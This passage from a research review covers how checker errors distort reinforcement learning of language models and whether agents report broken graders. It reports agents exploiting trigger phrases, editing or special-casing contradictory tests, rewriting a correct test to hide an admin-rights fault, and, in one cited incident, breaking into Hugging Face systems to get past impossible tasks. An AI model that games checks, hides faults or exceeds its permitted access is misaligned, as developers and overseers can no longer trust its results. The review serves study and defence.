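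| J | False acceptances (a) | False rejections (b) | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning matches the theory in every row. With J at −0.1, the checker was only slightly worse than chance, yet training destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Rad and colleagues note that answers over the length limit also received a reward of zero, which may have lowered the real J further.

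The experiment stopped after 1,410 updates, when the models trained on noisy rewards were still behind, so it doesn't confirm that noisy training eventually catches up. Many developers also penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. With that penalty, the theory predicts that a lower J permanently reduces accuracy.

At a J of 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their formulas predict that a checker with no false rejections gives faster progress at that stage. The division by σ is a more likely explanation. At the start of training, when about 87% of answers were wrong, σ was 0.19 for the checker that made only false rejections and 0.44 for the one that made only false acceptances. Dividing by σ therefore makes the first checker's signal 2.3 times as strong as the second's.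 The real difference was probably smaller, because many groups of eight would have contained no accepted answer.

### Random errors

Some models tolerate many random reward errors. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every reward on a random share of them. With rewards reversed on 40% of the problems (J = 0.2), the model's score on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a best of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. With rewards reversed on 50% (J = 0), training failed.

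However, this model needed little information from the checker. In another experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to". The model's score peaked at 70.21% and later declined. They conclude that training mostly brought out reasoning habits that the model already had. A score of 72% is therefore weak evidence that a model can recover the truth from noisy rewards.

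Other models are less tolerant of checker errors. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study with rewards reversed on 30% of the questions, although J was 0.4. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) attributes such differences to how well a model already fits the task. They may also arise because some models have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on newly generated arithmetic. Correct rewards clearly improved it, while random or wrong ones produced little or no gain.

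Errors in the answer key can do more damage than random reversals of the reward. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used a model's own wrong answers as the key for a varying share of its training questions. Accuracy fell steadily as that share rose, with a measurable loss at 20–30%. When every key was wrong, the model scored 8.6 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than with correct keys. These keys reward a mistake the model already tends to make, whereas random reversals reward all wrong answers equally.

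### Errors a model can trigger

The formula for J assumes that a checker is equally likely to accept any wrong answer. If the checker instead accepts every answer with a certain feature, the model can learn to produce that feature. Such an *exploitable error* can be rare at first. Suppose a checker's only error is accepting any answer that contains a certain word, and 1% of wrong answers contain it. J is then 0.99. If the model learns to use the word every time, a rises to 1 and J falls to 0.

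In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and exploitable errors. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and added one type of error at a time to a perfect checker. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B solved 20.6% of the sums and OLMo3-7B solved 16.2%.

| Checker's error | Qwen3-1.7B after training | OLMo3-7B after training |
|---|---|---|
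| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The two words had different effects because the models learned different habits. They put "Certainly" at the start of mostly correct working, but with "python" they wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

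Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, the checker accepts everything and the model stops learning. Its final accuracy depends on what it learned or forgot on the way. To predict this, Egashira and colleagues measured how often a phrase appeared before training and the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to answers containing it. They then trained a model with each phrase as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

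| Trigger | Share of initial answers | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

A trigger phrase does the most harm when it is common and accompanies bad answers. When the trigger was "reason step by", the model only repeated its instructions. A rarer phrase that accompanies bad answers, such as "let me verify", can disappear before the model learns to exploit it. Trigger phrases that accompany good answers spread during training, and accuracy then stops improving.

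A checker with fewer errors can do more harm. When a checker accepted answers slightly above or below the correct number, the model stopped improving early. When it accepted only those on one side, its initial error rate was lower but the model's final accuracy was worse, probably because the reward pushed the model towards answers that were consistently too high or consistently too low.

False rejections are less dangerous when the model can avoid them. Egashira and colleagues tried a checker that rejected every answer in English, so almost all correct answers failed at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repeated English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both models then improved at arithmetic, but later than usual.

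Similar failures occur without planted errors. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck answers that a matcher had rejected. After they trained this judge to be more accurate, it accepted 62% of the correct answers in a fixed set, up from 49%, and fewer of the answers it accepted were wrong. But after about 450 steps of training with this judge, the model being graded began to submit a single symbol such as "{" or long strings of gibberish, and the judge accepted them. The model's reward rose sharply while its true accuracy fell. The original, less accurate judge did not fail this way during training, although direct tests showed that the same kinds of answer could fool it. The model being graded may not have been capable enough to find those weaknesses.

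### What a monitor should look for

A checker's error rates can change even if the checker stays the same, because the model's answers change. Huang and colleagues found that matchers rejected a larger share of right answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the false-acceptance rate of a judge with no answer key rose from 32% to 83% as the models writing the answers became stronger. That study did not involve reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how much of this change would occur during training. Experiments with planted errors give clearer evidence. When Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept approximate answers, its false-acceptance rate reached almost 100% by about step 50.

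Xu and colleagues report that the share of questions with at least one false rejection rose to 46.7% in one training run and 50.5% in another. This share is cumulative and cannot fall, so its rise does not show that the checker got worse. The rate of false rejections at each step is more useful, and it reached about 20% of all answers on average.

Testing the checker before training is therefore not enough. A monitor should regularly use a more reliable checker to recheck a random sample of the answers accepted from the current model. The sample can be small. If 10% of accepted answers are exploits, 30 random rechecks have a 96% chance of including at least one. Rechecking a separate sample of rejected answers would reveal false rejections.

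The monitor should also look for words or formats that are becoming more common among accepted answers. Harmless habits can spread in the same way, so such a pattern can only indicate which answers to recheck. A rising reward doesn't show that the checker is sound, because learning and exploitation both produce it. If the reward suddenly falls, the monitor should first check whether the grader ran at all, as in the LEGO-RL example.

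### Corrections and their limits

A designer who knows a and b can use the correction described earlier, (R̂ − a)/J. It must come after GRPO's normalisation, because subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation would otherwise cancel it. The correction also amplifies noise when J is small. At a J of 0.1, it makes the gap between accepted and rejected answers ten times as large.

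Gupta and Joshi describe another correction, which needs only the false-rejection rate. It estimates this rate during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a small model. When a matcher rejected certain formats, the method raised the trained model's score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real checkers' errors, the gain was 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even when given the true error rates.

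Adjusting for average error rates cannot remove an exploitable error either. The formula gives every accepted answer the same corrected reward, so a wrong answer containing "python" still gets as much reward as a right one.

Another option is to send every rejected answer to a second checker, which can restore a signal that false rejections have removed. Early in one of the runs that Xu and colleagues studied, the matcher found no right answer for 50% of the questions, when the true figure was 35%. Their second checker, a small language model, improved scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, according to Gupta and Joshi. The untuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments added 2.3 points but increased training time by 25.7%.

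A second checker can also make matters worse. Suppose it wrongly accepts a fraction a₂ of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a fraction b₂ of right ones, independently of the first. The combined error rates are

false acceptances: a + (1 − a)a₂

false rejections: b × b₂

The matcher and judge with published rates on MATH-500 would together reject only 1.7% of correct answers, but they would accept 33.6% of wrong ones. J would fall from 0.90 for the matcher alone to 0.65. To raise J above the matcher's, this judge would have to accept fewer than about 9% of wrong answers. Adding more judges may not help much, because their errors are often correlated.

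Huang and colleagues found that judges that write out their reasoning were easy to fool, while judges trained to give only a verdict were much harder to fool. In one training run, a verdict-only judge's rewards stayed within 0.004 of those from a more reliable judge.

Developers can also harden a judge by training it on known triggers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, this reduced the average number of false acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found triggers that made the hardened judges accept between 8.75% and 31% of wrong answers, and one such trigger is enough for an optimiser to exploit.

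Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on some training steps and the faulty one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten prevented most of the harm from the trigger "Certainly" and from accepting approximate answers. With the trigger "python", training still collapsed at that rate, and preventing the collapse required the perfect checker on every second step. In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The faulty checker then accepted all its answers, so the model learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.

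## Whether language-model agents notice and report a broken grader

A second checker takes time and makes errors of its own. A language-model agent may be able to do some of the checking itself, because it usually receives a written description of the task as well as the tests. Suppose the description asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and a test requires the function to reject 7. The description and the test then disagree. As with the dust counter and the scale, the disagreement reveals a fault but not which source is wrong. Developers can settle that in advance by telling the agent to trust the description.

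The agent then has to notice the conflict, report it, and not exploit it. These can occur separately, since an agent that never notices a bad test may still fail it honestly, and one that notices may cheat without reporting it. Most experiments measure exploitation, which is the easiest of the three to observe.

### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, created programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took 103 short, difficult problems from a collection called LiveCodeBench and 349 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

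- A *one-off* change makes one expected value wrong. For example, a test that required f(2) = 4 now requires f(2) = 5.
- A *conflicting* change adds the wrong test and keeps the right one, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

For the software bugs, the researchers kept an altered task only if both the known correct fix and the unchanged code failed its tests. The agents could read and edit the test files, and the researchers told them which tests each attempt had failed. The researchers also instructed the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description.

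GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. Agents cheated more on tasks that were easy in their original form, so the difficulty of the programming alone does not explain the cheating.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short problems. GPT-5 passed 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems with looser instructions and 1% with the strictest. The rate for o3, another OpenAI model, fell from over 85% to 33%. On the conflicting software tasks, stricter wording reduced GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

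Zhong and colleagues then let agents end a run by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for a human. On the conflicting software tasks, this reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only slightly, so the agents can't have given up on many sound tasks they would otherwise have solved.

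### What a pass shows about noticing

Passing one of these tasks shows that the agent broke the rules, but not that it knew the test was wrong. One task was to stop using outdated database settings, but the altered test required the outdated setting to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and said this was for backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model was making an excuse or had misunderstood the task.

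Passing a conflicting task is better evidence that the agent noticed the conflict. No ordinary function returns both 4 and 5 for the same input, so an agent that writes code to do this has probably worked out that the tests require both. A failure is harder to interpret because the agent may have refused to cheat, cheated unsuccessfully or run out of attempts.

Without the option to flag a task, agents had to keep submitting solutions even if they had already identified the problem. When GPT-5 could flag a task and stop, its exploitation rate fell by 45 percentage points, so it could probably recognise many of the faults it had been exploiting.

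Companies' tests of newer models also focus on exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an exploit rate of 37.5% for that model on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% with a prompt that discouraged cheating. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. A low exploit rate doesn't show whether the model told anyone about the fault.

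### Measuring noticing directly

Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, tested whether a model could find the conflict before any agent started work. They altered the tests of 349 SWE-bench tasks and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether each task's description and tests were compatible. The model could inspect and run the code, and its final judgment was the majority of five verdicts. It missed 39.8% of the conflicts and raised a false alarm on 2.3% of the original tasks. At these rates, most of its alarms would be false if only one task in a hundred had a broken test.

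Biyani and Dvijotham's own method, SpecGuard, uses three agents:

1. The first reads the description and the code, but not the tests, and writes a formal specification in the proof-checking language Lean.
2. The second translates the tests into Lean.
3. The third connects the two translations, and Lean checks whether the specification fails any of the tests.

Hiding the tests from the first agent keeps a bad test from influencing how that agent reads the task. The robot's technician did the opposite, calibrating the scale against the faulty counter. However, the same model plays all three roles, so the agents could still misread the task in the same way.

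The table compares the two methods, both using GPT-5.6 Sol.

| | Conflicts found | Undecided | Conflicts missed | False alarms on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model as judge | 60.2% | 0% | 39.8% | 2.3% |
| SpecGuard | 57.0% | 34.9% | 8.1% | 6.0% |

SpecGuard and the judge found similar numbers of conflicts. SpecGuard missed fewer mainly because it left a third of the tasks undecided, whereas the judge approved the tasks whose conflicts it did not find. A developer who held back the undecided tasks as well as the flagged ones would catch about 92% of the conflicts, but would also hold back roughly 24% of the sound tasks. There was no clear answer for 51 of the 349 tasks, because the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentioned.

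A proof in Lean shows that the two translations conflict, but not that they are faithful to the originals. Biyani and Dvijotham checked 60 of the proved conflicts by hand and judged 52 of the formalisations faithful. They also tried SpecGuard on 22 conflicts that arose naturally in public software projects. It found nine, missed one and left twelve undecided.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) examines the unaltered tests of SWE-bench Verified. A model judge flagged tests that seemed to require more than the task description did. On average, 31% of the 30 best public submissions solved a flagged task, compared with 88% for an unflagged one. One would expect such a gap if the flagged tests were rejecting correct fixes. Harder tasks were also flagged more often, but the gap was still over 50 percentage points among tasks of similar difficulty. According to the paper, the judge may have been responding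 to other features of hard tasks.

### From noticing to reporting

Agents often notice a fault without reporting it. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) tested eight models on nine programming problems whose checkers already had known defects, such as rejecting valid answers. The models worked under five sets of conditions, for 1,800 runs in total. Another model found concerns about the tests in the agents' visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of the runs, but the agents mentioned a problem in their final answer in only 12%.

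About 14% of these concerns were too general or named something other than the real defect. The search covered only visible reasoning, so it could not find faults that an agent noticed but never wrote about.

Gomez then tested two remedies. One was a tool for reporting a suspected defect to an independent authority. The other was a policy document that prohibited editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers.

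| Conditions | Runs with an exploit | Runs with a report through the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | No tool |
| Tool only | 15.0% | 16.4% |
| Policy only | 9.7% | No tool |
| Both | 5.3% | 26.4% |

Combining the tool and the policy worked best and had no detectable effect on how many problems the agents solved. A short instruction against cheating, without the tool or the policy, reduced exploits only to 16.9%. Gemini 3.5 Flash exploited the tests more often when it had only the tool or only the policy. When agents had both, all the remaining exploits came from the two Gemini models.

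Of the 154 reports sent through the tool, 153 named the real defect, and only two came from runs where the agent also exploited the test. The reports revealed defects in 73 runs where the search of the agents' reasoning had found none.

The experiment didn't measure false alarms, because every problem that offered the reporting tool had a real defect. Gomez also ran nine problems with sound checkers, but agents didn't have the tool for those. An agent that reported every test as broken could have done well if it guessed the type of defect correctly. The instructions also said that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests, so part of the tool's effect may have come from this advice.

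### When the agent blames a correct test

An agent can notice a conflict and still blame the wrong source. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) first gave agents ten maintenance tasks in which the program was correct and its test was out of date, so the right repair was to update the test. The agents kept notes for later sessions, and often wrote that they should update the test whenever it conflicted with the program.

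The researchers then reversed the situation in 50 new cases, where the test was correct and the program contained a faulty safeguard that the agent could not edit. The right response was to leave the test failing and report the problem. Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test to hide the fault in 82% of runs when it had its notes and in 3% when it did not. In one case, a program gave administrator rights to users with an unknown role, and agents rewrote the test to require it to do so.

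The notes seem to have impaired isolation more than detection. The agents could still see from the failing test that something was wrong, but their notes pointed them to the wrong source. Across five models, in 79% of the tests that hid a fault, the program's faulty output replaced the correct expected value, so the test no longer disagreed with the program.

Sonnet 5 hid the fault less often, in 0.8% of runs, when it received the full record of the earlier sessions instead of its own notes. The full record included the evidence that the old test was out of date, which a short rule in the notes can easily leave out.

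The notes had a similar effect on the conflicting tasks from *ImpossibleBench*, where they raised Claude Opus 4.8's exploit rate from 29% to 74%. Liang and colleagues found that the increase was larger for stronger Sonnet and Opus models, but the rate for Claude Fable 5, the strongest model they tested, rose only from 18% to 19%.

### Graders that accept too much

In the experiments with broken graders described so far, the fault made honest work fail. An agent that can't pass honestly loses little by reporting the fault. A grader that accepts bad work is a harder test of honesty, because reporting it could reduce the agent's reward.

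In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks that they could solve honestly or by exploiting shortcuts. The exploit rate ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which had the same initial training but less emphasis on reinforcement learning afterwards, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training differed in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't prove that reinforcement learning caused the difference.

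In 72% of the exploit episodes, the agent explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the checking program, worked out that the program did not examine part of the required work, and submitted invented results instead of reporting the flaw. In its reasoning, it described this as a way to produce a valid submission in limited time.

Agents rarely attempted exploits on the 26 long engineering tasks in *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). Reviewers found attempts in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across 14 models. No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score, because the grader ran separately and used its own copy of the checking code. The 1.3% rate isn't directly comparable with rates on impossible tasks, because agents here could raise their scores by doing better engineering.

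The study also shows how well agents estimate the error in a measure that overstates the quality of their work. The agents could develop their solutions on example cases, but their final score came from hidden ones. On average, their work scored about 18 points higher on the examples, while they predicted a gap of only 5.5 points. In half of the runs, the agent mentioned a risk that its solution would do worse on new cases. The predictions in those runs were just as overoptimistic as the rest, so these agents had detected a possible error in the measure but underestimated its size.

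### Whether reports stay reliable when they earn reward

A developer could train agents to report faults by rewarding them for it. After an incident in July 2026, according to Gomez, OpenAI proposed rewarding agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had been given tasks that were impossible as configured. Instead of reporting the problem, they looked for workarounds and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They continued even after obtaining the correct answer, because they wrongly believed the grader would check how they had found it. OpenAI identified "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the causes.

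Agents rewarded for reporting broken tests may learn to report sound ones too. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point and any report earns 0.5. If an agent can solve a hard but sound task only 20% of the time, a false report earns more on average than honest work. Training would then favour giving up and reporting the test as broken.

Checking the reports changes this. Suppose a confirmed report earns 0.5 points and a refuted one costs 0.5. Let q be the probability that the test is broken, and suppose an honest solution never passes a broken test. Reporting then earns more than honest work when

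0.5q − 0.5(1 − q) > 0.2(1 − q)

or when q is above about 0.58. The agent now gains from a report only if the test is more likely than not to be broken. However, an exploit that succeeds more than half the time would still earn more than a confirmed report. The person or program that checks the reports also becomes a reward sensor, and if it accepts persuasive but false reports, the agent can learn to write them.

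Some evidence suggests that training can make reports more honest. Gomez cites OpenAI's work on *confessions*, which uses reinforcement learning to train models to disclose their own misbehaviour after a task. But agents can also misuse a reporting system when they benefit from it. Gomez describes a 2026 study by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors, although this setting differs from a single agent reporting a broken test.

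Pressure to be critical can cause false alarms even without a reward. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues let models write notes after conversations with users who had suffered because earlier feedback missed their mistakes. With these notes, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%. A reward for finding faults could have a similar effect unless it also penalised false alarms.

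None of these experiments trained agents to report broken graders and then counted their false reports on sound ones. A developer who rewards reports should therefore mix sound and broken graders in training and evaluation, and reward the agent for not reporting the sound ones.

### A separate observer

Another option is to have the model report in a separate role that isn't rewarded for passing the test. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds such a role, called the *observer*, to the language model Qwen3.6-27B. The observer shares the assistant's weights and answers questions about the assistant's behaviour. In training, the researchers reward it for accurate answers, which they check against what the assistant does.

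The researchers tested whether the observer could recognise several kinds of misbehaviour, including lying and reward hacking. Its mean AUROC was 0.907, where guessing would score 0.5. The untrained assistant scored 0.776 when asked directly, and an outside model that read the transcript scored 0.828. Similar training without a separate role raised the assistant's score to 0.877, so most of the improvement didn't depend on separating the roles.

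Access to the assistant's own computation also seems to help, since two larger models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But the reward-hacking test contained just 40 cases. If half were positive, a score of 0.9 would have a standard error of about 0.05, so small differences between methods on that test would mean little.

The observer reports on the agent's conduct rather than on the grader. It might reveal that an agent exploited a test, but someone would still have to find out whether the test was broken. The observer also shares the assistant's knowledge, so if the assistant misreads the task and judges a bad test to be correct, the observer may make the same mistake.
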